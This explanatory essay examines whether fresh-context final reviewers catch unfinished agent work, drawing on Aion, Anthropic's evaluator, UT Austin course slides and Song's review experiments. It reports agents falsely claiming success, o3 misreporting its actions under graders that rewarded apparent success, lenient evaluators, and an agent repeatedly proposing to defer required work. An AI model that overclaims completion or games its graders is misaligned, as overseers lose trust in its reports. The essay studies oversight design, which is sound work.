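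Rushing near the context limit is a different problem, because it depends on how much room the agent appears to have left. Anthropic saw this "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had largely gone in Opus 4.5, so it seems to be specific to certain models and not a general effect of long histories. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), some agents did most of the task, judged it finished, and quit with substantial time remaining, so a shortage of time doesn't explain why they stopped early.

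### Can a false account become the basis for later work?

A mistake in the history can also lead to further mistakes if the agent uses it as a premise. Older research on "hallucination snowballing" found that after a model makes a false statement, it often writes text that agrees with it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how earlier mistakes affect later steps of a long, simple task. The researchers inserted different rates of error into the record of a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the error rate rose, so the content of the history mattered as well as its length. Larger models also showed this effect, but Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment measured accuracy on individual steps and did not test whether models can judge that a task is complete.

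*Let It Go* comes closer to the idea behind Aion's reviewer. It defines *Narrative Lock-in* as an agent's tendency to treat a fluent, consistent explanation as established fact about the task. When that explanation is false, it still enters the agent's record of the task's progress and affects how the agent reads evidence, plans and acts. User corrections and the agent's own reflection often fail because they may accept the same false premise.

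The researchers deliberately tried to trigger this lock-in across eight task domains with four models. They describe it as reproducible and measurable, but call their results preliminary. Because the results are preliminary and the lock-in was deliberately induced, the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it arises in ordinary work.

Their remedy, called Nexus, adds outside supervision. An "Observer" records what the agent did, a "WorldMap" keeps a structured account of the state of the task, and a "Mentor" looks for claims that don't match the evidence. Nexus reduced the time agents spent on a wrong path and improved their recovery. It still keeps a history of the run in the Observer's log, but separates that record of events from the agent's interpretation of them.

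### What would a fresh context leave unchanged?

Several explanations for premature completion don't depend on the history, and the most important is training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a training task is easy, a model that reports success has usually done the work, so the reward never distinguishes finishing from claiming to finish. On a harder task, the work takes more effort, but claiming success is still easy. OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether this training pressure causes overclaiming. If it does, a fresh copy of the model will have learned the same habit, though it may be less likely to overclaim about work it didn't do.

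Agents also falsely claim success when their history shows no progress. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that navigate and handle objects, and found many that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may use the success report as a default way to leave, and the study can't establish which. Some models instead failed to report success after reaching the goal, which a general bias towards claiming completion would not explain. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around.

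On the same robot-control tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), OpenAI's Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), while two systems built on Claude Opus did so on 13 of 38 (34.2%) and 11 of 41 (26.8%). The difference could reflect training, but the samples are small, and each model also produced its own history, which could explain the difference instead.

A reviewer may be bad at finding errors, or bad at acting on them. Anthropic's separate evaluator initially had both problems. It tested the application superficially, and when it found real problems, it sometimes reasoned that they weren't a big deal and approved the work. The evaluator hadn't built the application, so bias toward its own work can't explain these failures. However, an evaluator from the same model may still favour a familiar style, which a new context doesn't hide. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation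 for Progress?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly.

Unclear requirements would mislead a fresh reviewer as well as the agent. The agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* stopped just short of satisfying a verifier they couldn't see. Some may have been careless, but others may have met every requirement they understood. Anthropic's engineers dealt with vague specifications by having the working agent and the evaluator agree on what "done" meant before each stage of the work.

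An anecdote published by O'Reilly also suggests that a long history isn't the only cause. A developer had told a Claude agent to fix every outstanding problem in the current release of a program, with no deadline. Over about six weeks, the agent suggested more than a dozen times that some of the work could wait for a later release, even though none was planned. In one message it quoted the instruction accurately and still offered to postpone some items, so it hadn't forgotten what it was told. A worker agent with its own fresh context, which included the instruction, made the same kind of suggestion.

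The first agent gave the worker its instructions and may have passed the habit on through their wording. Both agents proposed a smaller task without hiding the unfinished items or falsely claiming completion. However, the developer thought that momentum within a conversation played a part, and used a fresh chat to analyse the old one. A new rule describing how a finished response should end seems to have helped most, although the developer had tried it for only a limited time.

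### Which experiment would tell the explanations apart?

Moving a review to a fresh session changes the length of the context, the apparent author of the work and the available information at once. To find which of these causes any bias, researchers would have to keep the tasks, artifacts, model, instructions and tools the same and change one feature of the judge's context at a time.

| Contexts to compare | Explanation under test |
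|---|---|
| No history, or irrelevant text as long as the history | A full context reduces checking |
| The history as the judge's own earlier turns, or as a document from someone else | The judge is lenient towards its own work |
| The full history, or one with neutral text in place of the assurances | Claims of progress bias the verdict |
| One assurance, or the same assurance in three wordings | The judge counts repeated evidence more than once |

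The neutral text must be as long as the assurances it replaces, and the actions and tool results must stay the same. *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* used a similar method to study cooperation. Seven models played four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the other. A longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. When the researchers replaced the history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, cooperation returned, so the content of the history had reduced cooperation in those games.

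If a judge accepts unfinished work even with no history, something other than the history must be the cause. Researchers could first give the judge an exact list of requirements, which would help if the task had been unclear. They could then show it where the defect is, which would help if it had missed the error. If the judge still approves the work after both steps, it has probably learned to be lenient.

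The set would need both finished and unfinished work. Otherwise, a context that simply made the judge reject more work, including good work, would appear to correct the bias.

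## How does a context-free final reviewer work, step by step?

Aion divides a forecasting job among six agents. An *Orchestrator* assigns the work, and other agents interpret the task, collect evidence and build the solution. A *Temporal Governor* checks the whole run for faults specific to time series, such as a forecast that uses data from after its start date. The *Final Reviewer* comes last and starts with as little context as possible. It is named "c-critic" in the code, and the project page by Zhan and colleagues describes its job as a "cold-start critique".

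### What does Aion's reviewer read?

The Final Reviewer decides whether the task is done based on the task's goal, the user's original prompt, the files on disk, and the harness's rules and protocols.

The original prompt matters because an agent that can't reach a target during a long run may start to treat an easier one as the goal. Its later notes will then describe success at the easier task. Aion therefore saves the prompt at the start in an *initial prompt anchor*, along with the stated metrics, constraints and non-goals. Agents can add clarifications to this record, but they can't overwrite the original block.

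If the run produced figures or tables, the reviewer opens them itself, because a remark in the history that a plot shows a good fit is only the working agents' interpretation.

The reviewer does see one piece of history, Aion's *context snapshot*. This short summary lists, for agents in later rounds, the decisions that still hold, the evidence they can count as verified, the open problems, and the history they can ignore. The harness refreshes it just before the final review. The reviewer may use it only to check that it is up to date and to look for open problems that the other agents missed. An unresolved problem in the snapshot can therefore count against completion, but an entry under "verified evidence" can't count towards it. This seems a sensible way to use a history that may be biased towards "done", because such a history is unlikely to contain too many warnings.

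The Orchestrator can still influence the review through the packet it sends to assign each agent its job. The packet has fields for the known inputs, the focus, the required reading and the permitted actions. Writing "confirm that the forecast file is valid" in the focus field, for example, would narrow the review before it starts.

### What happens when the reviewer objects?

The Final Reviewer sends the run back into the main loop if it finds a blocking problem, a gap, a reason to return to an earlier stage, or a promising next action. The last condition is unusually broad because a result can meet every requirement and still leave something worth trying. A reviewer that follows it literally will reject finished work. That may suit a forecasting competition, where a lower error is always better, but a user who wanted one bug fixed would pay for improvements they never requested.

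Aion's recheck protocol requires the working agent to answer each objection separately. The agent states whether it accepts the objection, what evidence it has and what is missing, how it plans to fix the problem, and what still blocks it. It then requests a recheck. The reviewer replies with a verdict, its reason, the remaining gap, the next change it requires, and one of three signals. "Continue" means there is more to do, "rebuttal-required" means the agent must answer an objection before it can go on, and "allow-stop" means the task is complete and no actions remain.

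The UT Austin course slides *Models should verify each other* teach a similar exchange for code. The reviewer numbers its findings, and the builder must answer each number exactly once, with a change, an objection, an investigation or an acknowledgment. A reply that leaves out, repeats or invents a number is invalid, so a simple program can tell when the builder has ignored a finding. In the slides' example, the reviewer complains that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The builder points to an existing test that covers this case and fails on the old code. The reviewer checks that test in the next round, so the outcome doesn't depend on which of the two is more persuasive.

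These replies bring part of the builder's account back into the review, so a recheck is less independent than the original check unless the builder makes only claims that the reviewer can test against the files.

Aion also has *release gates*, which turn test results and scores into a decision. They separate hard thresholds, warning thresholds, conditions for returning to an earlier state, and conditions for manual review. In a sales forecast, for example, a missing row could be a hard failure, a score worse than a simple baseline could be a warning, and using future sales could be a reason to abandon the approach. A *completion gate record* then shows which checks the run passed, whether the work drifted from the original prompt, how many actions remain, and why the harness let the run stop.

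When agents disagree about whether the task is done, the Final Reviewer outranks the Temporal Governor, which outranks the Orchestrator and all other agents. The Final Reviewer's decision overrides earlier approvals, and the Orchestrator may not weaken an objection or "summarize away" a blocking problem. Without this rule, the Orchestrator could report "the forecast is invalid" as "minor issues remain".

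This ranking also lets the Final Reviewer overrule an earlier objection. The Temporal Governor can delay completion over a concern about the time series "unless the Final Reviewer later decides otherwise". An agent that knows little about the run can therefore overrule a specialist that has followed it from the start. This is riskier than overruling an approval, since an objection usually points to something specific that a newcomer could overlook. Aion reduces this risk somewhat because a strict objection stays binding until someone resolves it.

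### The procedure in general

Most of Aion's machinery is specific to Aion. A simpler version of the review, which also borrows from Anthropic's and UT Austin's designs, could look like this:

```
final_review(task, rules, artifacts):
    frozen    = a read-only copy of the artifacts
    reviewer  = a new model instance with an empty context
    checklist = reviewer lists the requirements in task and rules
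                (before it opens any artifact)

    for each item in checklist:
        reviewer tests the item on a scratch copy of frozen
        reviewer records "met", "not met" or "cannot tell",
            together with the evidence

    if every item is "met":
        return PASS, with the evidence
    otherwise:
        return FINDINGS: each open item, its location, the evidence
```

The harness keeps the run open until the function returns a pass. After each fix, it freezes a new copy and calls the function again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

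The frozen copy makes clear which version the verdict applies to. If an agent edits files while the reviewer is reading them, the reviewer may approve a mixture of old and new code that never existed as a whole. According to UT Austin's slides, people commonly misunderstand read-only access as making a recorded copy unnecessary. In the course's setup, the reviewer gets a record of every change since a chosen starting point, including new files not yet under version control, and can read the surrounding project for background. A frozen copy also lets the harness confirm afterwards that the agent delivered the version the reviewer approved.

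Using a new reviewer for every round is also worth the extra work in some cases. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's platform for running agents that works this way. The user writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with instructions for checking them. After each draft, the platform starts a new grader, which receives the rubric, opens the artifact and checks all of it. A reviewer that remembered its earlier findings might check only whether the agent had fixed those, and miss a new fault the fix introduced. However, each new grader has to repeat every test the previous draft passed.

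This grader is the same model as the writer and has the same tools, so only its separate context makes it independent. UT Austin has OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude review each other's work, because two instances of one model may miss the same errors.

### Why write the checklist first?

If the reviewer lists the requirements before reading the report, it can find missing parts by looking for requirements that nothing in the artifacts satisfies. A reviewer that starts with a polished report may instead use the headings as a checklist and ask whether each part is good, which wouldn't reveal a missing part.

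The wording of a task is often too loose to test, though. In the example by Nowicki and Bhat, an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task lists seven topics, including "demand charges", the fees a utility adds for peak power use. A grader that only has to confirm that the brief covers this topic can approve the brief if it has any paragraph about it. The rubric instead requires the brief to give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with vague criteria approves everything by default.

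A reviewer that has to write its own checklist can miss requirements that the task doesn't state. The person who wrote this rubric required a charging company's losses to come from its official financial filings, not from a news article. The task asks only for "named-operator economics", so a reviewer given only the task couldn't infer that requirement. If it invented its own requirement, it might reject work that the user would accept. Aion's reviewer gets some of this detail from the harness's rules. Otherwise the user has to supply it.

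### What does the recorded evidence add?

The first draft of the charger brief met five of the seven requirements. It gave no number for demand charges, and it cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The writer added a price per kilowatt and replaced the article with a document from the website of the SEC, the American financial regulator. The grader opened the document and rejected it because it was a press release EVgo had filed as an attachment. The next version cited EVgo's annual report, and the grader passed it about 13 minutes after the run started.

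The evidence also lets a person check the grader, which seems to have been wrong in this case. The rubric required figures from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report. The run took place in May 2026, but the brief uses the annual report for 2024, and EVgo should have filed several newer reports by then. The rubric also required a quotation that supports the figure, but the quotation in the final brief is only the heading of a table of income and expenses and doesn't contain the net loss. The grader accepted both the older report and the quotation. Anyone who reads the list of sources can find these mistakes, which would have been hidden if the grader had only returned "satisfied".

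The reviewer must be able to answer "cannot tell" because some requirements can't be checked from the artifacts alone. If a user asked the agent to read every file in a folder, the reviewer would need the execution records to check that it did. Other requirements contradict each other. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader on Anthropic's platform ends the loop with the result "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the deliverable, for example because the rubric and the task description conflict. A reviewer that could only accept or reject would have to guess, or send the agent back to fix a problem in the task itself.

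### Why may the reviewer run things but not change them?

A reviewer that repairs the problems it finds becomes a builder, and nobody independent has checked its repair. If it makes the repair without reporting it, the user never learns that the agent's claim to have finished was wrong. UT Austin therefore allows only the builder to write.

Reading alone isn't enough either. Anthropic had a single agent build an application for making simple video games. The result looked roughly right at first, but the game characters on the screen didn't respond to input because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. Nothing in the interface showed where the fault was, and a reviewer with only a screenshot could have approved the application.

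In the scratch copy, the reviewer can run a program, create temporary files and even break things without affecting the work. Some checks have effects outside the copy, such as sending a test email or submitting another competition entry, so the reviewer needs explicit limits on those.

### Why keep the builder's summary out?

A UT Austin course warns that the builder's diagnosis can anchor the review. In its example, stored data leaks from one customer to another. An agent changes the key under which the program stores each entry, adds a test, and declares the fix correct. A reviewer that reads this explanation will probably examine the key. A reviewer that starts from the original complaint is more likely to notice if the data also leaks in some other way.

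However, the user in this example told the agent to fix the key, so the diagnosis is part of the task and remains there even if the reviewer doesn't see the builder's summary. For such cases, the course includes a category of finding called "premise", which the reviewer uses if the goal or an assumption behind it is wrong.

All this is reasoning about the design, not an experimental result. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* cautions that a fresh context doesn't make a model smarter. A second agent that sees the same account and does the same work has almost no chance of finding something new, so the reviewer needs different evidence or a different job, such as trying to prove the work wrong.

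### A checklist for a sales forecast

Zhan and colleagues tested Aion on a grocery sales forecasting task from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. They rebuilt the task on a local server with five of the stores and all the product categories. The agent sees sales up to 30 July 2017 and has to forecast the next 16 days. The server hides the true sales for those days and uses them to score each submission.

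A reviewer can start with the size of the file. The forecast needs one row for each combination of store, product family and day:

5 stores × 33 families × 16 days = 2,640 rows

Zhan and colleagues state every number here except the 33, which follows from the others. The reviewer should compare the combinations themselves, because a file with one missing row and one duplicate row can still have the right total.

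It is harder to check which information the forecast uses. Suppose the agent predicts each day's sales from the sales seven days earlier, a method that uses a seven-day lag. The forecast for 31 July then uses sales from 24 July, and the forecast for 6 August uses sales from 30 July, the last day with known sales. The forecast for 7 August needs sales from 31 July, which the agent also has to predict. The lag is therefore available only for the first seven days, or 7 × 5 × 33 = 1,155 rows. The other 1,485 rows, more than half of the file, need another input. (Zhan and colleagues give the missing dates as 31 July to 6 August, but the forecast for 15 August needs sales from 8 August, so the gap is two days longer.) A faulty program could fill those rows with zeros and still produce a file of the right size and format.

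A checklist for this task might contain the following items.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| Each store, family and day has exactly one forecast | Compare the combinations with those in the test file | The number of missing, extra and duplicate rows |
| The forecast covers 31 July to 15 August 2017 | List the dates | The first date, the last date and the number of different dates |
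| Every forecast is a usable number | Look for blanks, text and negative values | The number of bad rows, with examples |
| No forecast uses sales from after 30 July | Trace each input in the code to its latest date | The line of code and the latest date it uses |
| The last nine days have a sensible substitute for the lag | Rerun the code and plot the forecasts by day | The plot and the line that supplies the substitute |
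| The reported score belongs to the delivered file | Find the score in the server's submission history and compare the files | The entry and the result of the comparison |

The reviewer has to take these requirements from the local task, not from its general knowledge of such tasks. The public competition asks for forecasts from 16 to 31 August, so a reviewer that relied on its memory of the competition might reject the local task's correct dates. The local task also allows the agent to use oil prices and holidays from the forecast period, while the store transaction records end on 30 July. A reviewer that rejected all data after that date would wrongly reject the oil prices.

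According to the trace of Aion's actual run, agents in the harness that had the history found the lag problem during the work, well before the Final Reviewer's context-free review. They marked the method as invalid and added a fallback before continuing.

### Did the reviewer improve Aion's forecast?

Zhan and colleagues compared one run of Aion with one run of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, without the harness. Both runs used the Qwen3.6-plus model and the same task file.

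| | OpenCode alone | With Aion |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the final submission (RMSLE) | 1.6811 | 0.4352 |
| Time | 4.5 minutes | 47.9 minutes |
| Files touched | 3 | 9 |
| Critique rounds | 0 | 3 |
| Method of the final forecast | LightGBM | Median of a recent week |

The score is the *root mean squared logarithmic error*. For n forecasts ŷ and true values y, it is

√[ (1/n) × Σ (log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1))² ]

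The logarithms make the error depend on ratios, so a forecast of 20 for true sales of 10 counts about as much as a forecast of 200 for 100. If every forecast in a run were wrong by the same factor, the two runs' errors of 1.6811 and 0.4352 would mean factors of about 5.4 and 1.5 (after adding one to each forecast and sales figure).

However, we can learn very little about the Final Reviewer from this comparison. OpenCode alone went straight to LightGBM, a program that learns by combining many decision trees, then submitted once and stopped. Aion's best result came from a much simpler forecast, the median of a recent week. One of Aion's rules is to keep a simple baseline for comparison, and that rule alone might have produced most of the gain. Aion also appears to have submitted more than once, and each submission returned a score on the hidden sales, which would have helped it choose between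 methods.

Zhan and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could explain part of the difference. The versions also differ in their agents, rules, memory, search for outside evidence and reviewers, and Aion took more than ten times as long. The harness required the Final Reviewer's approval before the run could end, but the case study includes no example of a defect that this reviewer found. Measuring the reviewer's effect would require running the full harness many times with and without the final check, and counting how often the reviewer approved unfinished work or rejected finished work.

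### How does Anthropic's evaluator differ?

Anthropic's harness for building applications also keeps the evaluator separate from the generator, which builds the application, but originally the evaluator took part throughout the run. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then builds the application in stages called sprints, and the evaluator grades each one. For the video-game application, the planner wrote a specification with 16 features spread over ten sprints.

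Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. When the generator finished, the evaluator opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It also tested the database and the interfaces between the parts of the program. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the sprint failed if any score fell below its threshold.

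The generator and evaluator wrote the contract before any code existed, so the generator couldn't adjust the criteria to fit what it had built. But the generator helped set those criteria, and if both agents overlooked a requirement, the evaluator would pass a sprint without it. Aion's reviewer is more independent because it goes back to the user's own prompt. A harness could use contracts during the work and the original prompt for the final check.

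To make the evaluator less lenient, the engineer who built it read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its instructions to prevent them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The tuning doesn't give an error rate, because the standard was one engineer's judgment. For a related evaluator of web designs, the engineer supplied examples with detailed scores to bring its scores closer to their own preferences.

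When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run, which made it much more like a final reviewer. In one test, the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator praised the program but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, both of which the specification required. After another round of work, the record button switched on and off but still recorded nothing. The generator had tested its own work before handing it over, so the evaluator caught unfinished work that the generator's own tests hadn't stopped it from submitting. The evaluator was less useful for judging how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

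Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also reports that agents with the platform's grader succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on hard problems. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. The feature combines a detailed rubric, a separate grader and repeated revision, so the gain can't be credited to the grader's fresh context alone.

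Anthropic's engineer found the evaluator unnecessary overhead for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably. Under UT Austin's rule, a review is worth making if the probability that it finds something new, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $100, the review is worth making when it has more than a 2% chance of catching an error that the agent missed.

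## Does a fresh session find more errors than the session that did the work?

The data in the second version of Song's paper give little reason to think that a fresh session finds more errors than a single self-review, although builders who move the final review to a fresh session expect it to find errors the agent would miss. Song tested *Cross-Context Review*, in which a new session receives only the finished artifact. The first version reported that fresh review clearly beat every alternative, but the second withdraws most of that claim.

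### How did Song test fresh review?

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact (150 in all): a factual error, a contradiction, something that would fail in its real environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function for counting business days skipped Sundays but counted Saturdays. A presentation script about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, credited it to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

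Opus 4.6 then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in total. In the first condition, it worked in a fresh session with only the artifact. In the second, it reviewed the artifact in the session that had produced it, and in the third it did so twice. In the fourth, it worked in a fresh session with the artifact and the user's original request. In all four conditions, it had to list the errors it found, with the location, type and severity of each.

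A program compared these lists with the planted errors. On average, the fresh reviewer with only the artifact reported 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not. It missed the other 3.6 planted errors.

*Precision* is the share of findings that match a planted error, here 1.4 / 4.5, or about 31%. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, here 1.4 / 5, or about 28%. *F1* combines them and is high only if both are high:

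F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rounded counts give about 29%. Song's own figure is 28.6%, because Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | p, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| One self-review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
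| Second self-review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equal, corrected for making three comparisons. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so only the advantage over a second self-review is statistically significant. The other two results don't show that the conditions are equal, because 30 artifacts may be too few to detect a difference.

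A single self-review found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh session did (28.3% against 27.1%). The fresh session had the higher F1 because fewer of its findings failed to match a planted error. Some of the unmatched findings may still be correct, because real defects that nobody had planted also counted as unmatched.

The fresh session with the original request is the condition most like Aion's final reviewer. It is also the better comparison with self-review, because both reviewers know the request and only the self-reviewer is supposed to have the history. It scored 3.3 points lower than a single self-review. Song did not test this difference, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if history harmed review. Perhaps knowing the request helped little here. Anyone who knows the Model Context Protocol can see that the script credits the wrong company, whatever the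 user asked for.

### Is a fresh session the better place for a second look?

Song now concludes more narrowly that any second review should be done in a fresh session. This conclusion relies on the one significant result, which is hard to interpret because of the instructions for the second self-review. According to Song's follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the prompt asked the model to check everything again, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". A reviewer that follows this instruction will repeat fewer of its earlier findings. If the program scores only the second list, the reviewer loses credit for errors it had already found.

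A fairer comparison would count all the errors that the two self-reviews found between them. In the first run, they found 53 of the 150 errors. One fresh review found 56 in that run, but only 37 and 29 in the other two.

Moving to a fresh session seems to have changed little about which errors the model noticed. The follow-up measures the overlap between two reviews with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. It was 59.9% for a self-review and a fresh review, 61.8% for two self-reviews from different runs, and 52.2% for two fresh reviews. Reviews by a different model overlapped less.

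### Why did the first version claim more?

The first version reported that fresh review beat one self-review (p = 0.008), fresh review with the request (p = 0.004) and the second self-review (p < 0.001). It concluded that "the benefit comes from context separation itself" and said that the ranking held in all three runs. But the significance tests used only the first run, and the scores for each run show that the ranking did not hold in all three.

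| F1 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| One self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Fresh review with only the artifact ranked first only in run 1. Its score fell by about 12 points from run 1 to run 2, even though the model, artifacts and errors were the same. This drop is larger than the difference between any two conditions' averages.

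Song later audited the records and excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its descriptions of findings also appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song therefore can't confirm that they are what the model wrote. Without this run, self-review's average F1 rises from 24.6% to 27.1%, and fresh review's advantage shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5.

Whether that advantage is significant depends on this one run. With it included, the p-value is 0.021, or about 0.042 after correcting for three comparisons, just under the usual threshold. The follow-up tests more kinds of reviewer and so corrects for nine comparisons, and by that standard the difference isn't significant even with the run included. Excluding records of doubtful origin is reasonable, but it leaves two self-review runs to compare with three fresh ones, and fresh review did worst in its third run. In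 the first two runs alone, fresh review averages 31.1% and self-review 27.1%. The experiment is too small and noisy to settle the question.

The paper's own history shows what fresh review can miss. Song had two fresh sessions review the draft, one after the other. The first found 15 errors, and the second found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. These were natural errors, and finding them was useful, but the paper still appeared with the false claim that the ranking held in every run. That mistake is much easier to see in the run-by-run scores than in a draft, and the corrections came from an audit of the experiment's records.

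### Did the self-reviewer really have the history?

The comparison makes sense only if the self-reviewer could read the conversation that produced the artifact. The first paper lists its context as "full history", but also says that Song ran out of Anthropic API credit and ran all the reviews through Claude Code's agent tool instead. This tool starts each review as a separate process, with its own context and "no carry-over".

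Someone could still have pasted the production conversation into the new session. According to the follow-up, the self-review prompt was meant to come after that conversation, but nobody recorded what the sessions received. If they received the conversation, the condition may have been closer to a fresh review with the history than to a true self-review. Otherwise, the self-reviewer and the fresh reviewer had the same instructions and artifact, and any difference between them would be due to chance or some unrecorded detail of the setup.

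Even a complete history would probably have been short, because the model wrote the artifacts from fixed prompts and the conversation may have been no more than a request and a reply. Song justifies the method by citing production sessions of more than 50,000 tokens, full of design decisions and intermediate reasoning, but nothing in the description of the experiment suggests that its sessions were like that.

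The original conversation would also have lacked the errors, because the model planted them in other sessions. A self-reviewer with that conversation could have found the errors more easily by comparing the altered artifact with the clean one. Song's argument for fresh review cites Tsui's blind spot, the difficulty models have in correcting errors in their own replies, but these errors were never in the self-reviewer's own reply.

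### How reliable is the scoring?

The program matches findings with planted errors by awarding points. A finding gets three points if it names the same line as the error, or one point if it names a line within five lines of it. It can also get up to four points for shared keywords and one for the right type of error. A finding with at least two points counts as a match.

A reviewer that flags a variable name on the line with the planted error therefore gets credit for finding that error. A reviewer that gives no line number must share at least a quarter of the keywords to get credit, even if it names the right error type and describes the error accurately. Song did not check the matches by hand.

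The keywords come mostly from descriptions in Korean, but the reviewers did not all write in Korean. According to the second version of the first paper, both kinds of fresh reviewer wrote in English and both kinds of self-reviewer in Korean. English may have helped the fresh reviewers reason, as Song suggests, but the program may also have missed some of their correct findings because its keywords are mostly Korean. Song argues that language can't explain the whole advantage of fresh review, because the fresh reviewer with the request also wrote in English and scored lower. The follow-up weakens this argument by reporting that in run 1, the run with the large advantage, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

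Nobody can rescore the reviews from the original text because the session that ran the experiment transcribed the findings into structured files and did not keep the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes the remaining records as unverified. Disclosing these problems makes the second version much more useful than the first, but the experiment is still weak evidence.

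### What did earlier work find about hiding the draft?

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on single answers. They had Llama 65B write a draft, list questions that would check its facts, answer those questions, and revise the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. When it then answers the check question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, it removes her from the list.

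The researchers varied what the model could see when it answered the check questions. In the *joint* variant, it wrote the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in its context. In the *two-step* variant, it answered all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the *factored* variant, it answered each question in a separate prompt, so it saw neither the draft nor its other answers.

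| Task and measure | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but on three of the four it added less than checking itself did. The best result for biographies, 71.4, came from a further step in which the model compared each fact in the draft with the independent answer. So it helped to hide the draft while the model gathered evidence and then show it for the verdict.

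The wording of the check questions also mattered. Precision on the category lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that stated the fact. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a model tends to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it is true. The same could happen to a fresh reviewer told to confirm that a file is valid.

This is clearer evidence for separation than Song's, because the researchers know what was in each prompt. But it comes from one 2023 model that answered from memory, without tools. The draft contained no evidence the model didn't already have, so hiding the draft lost no information. An agent's history, however, may contain test results that a reviewer without access to it would have to reproduce.

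### Does separate checking help with mathematical proofs?

Mathematical proofs are well suited to fresh review. A proof's validity depends on the problem and the text of the proof, so a verifier doesn't need to see the failed attempts that came before it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the scoring rules. The researchers noticed that when a model writes and assesses a proof in the same response, it tends to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily finds flaws.

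That observation agrees with the case for separate review, but it comes without a rate, and context was not the only difference between the two models. The writer began as a copy of the verifier, so it had already learned to find errors in proofs, but the researchers then trained it further to write them. This extra training may have weakened its judgment. The researchers' solution was to train the writer to judge its own work too. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward for each response is

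R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and m measures whether the problems described in the self-assessment are real and justify its score. A flawless proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the writer fully admits the failure and explains it well, and nothing if the writer claims that the proof is perfect. A false claim of success is therefore worth less than an honest admission, which is the distinction that Smyth and colleagues suspect is missing from some other training.

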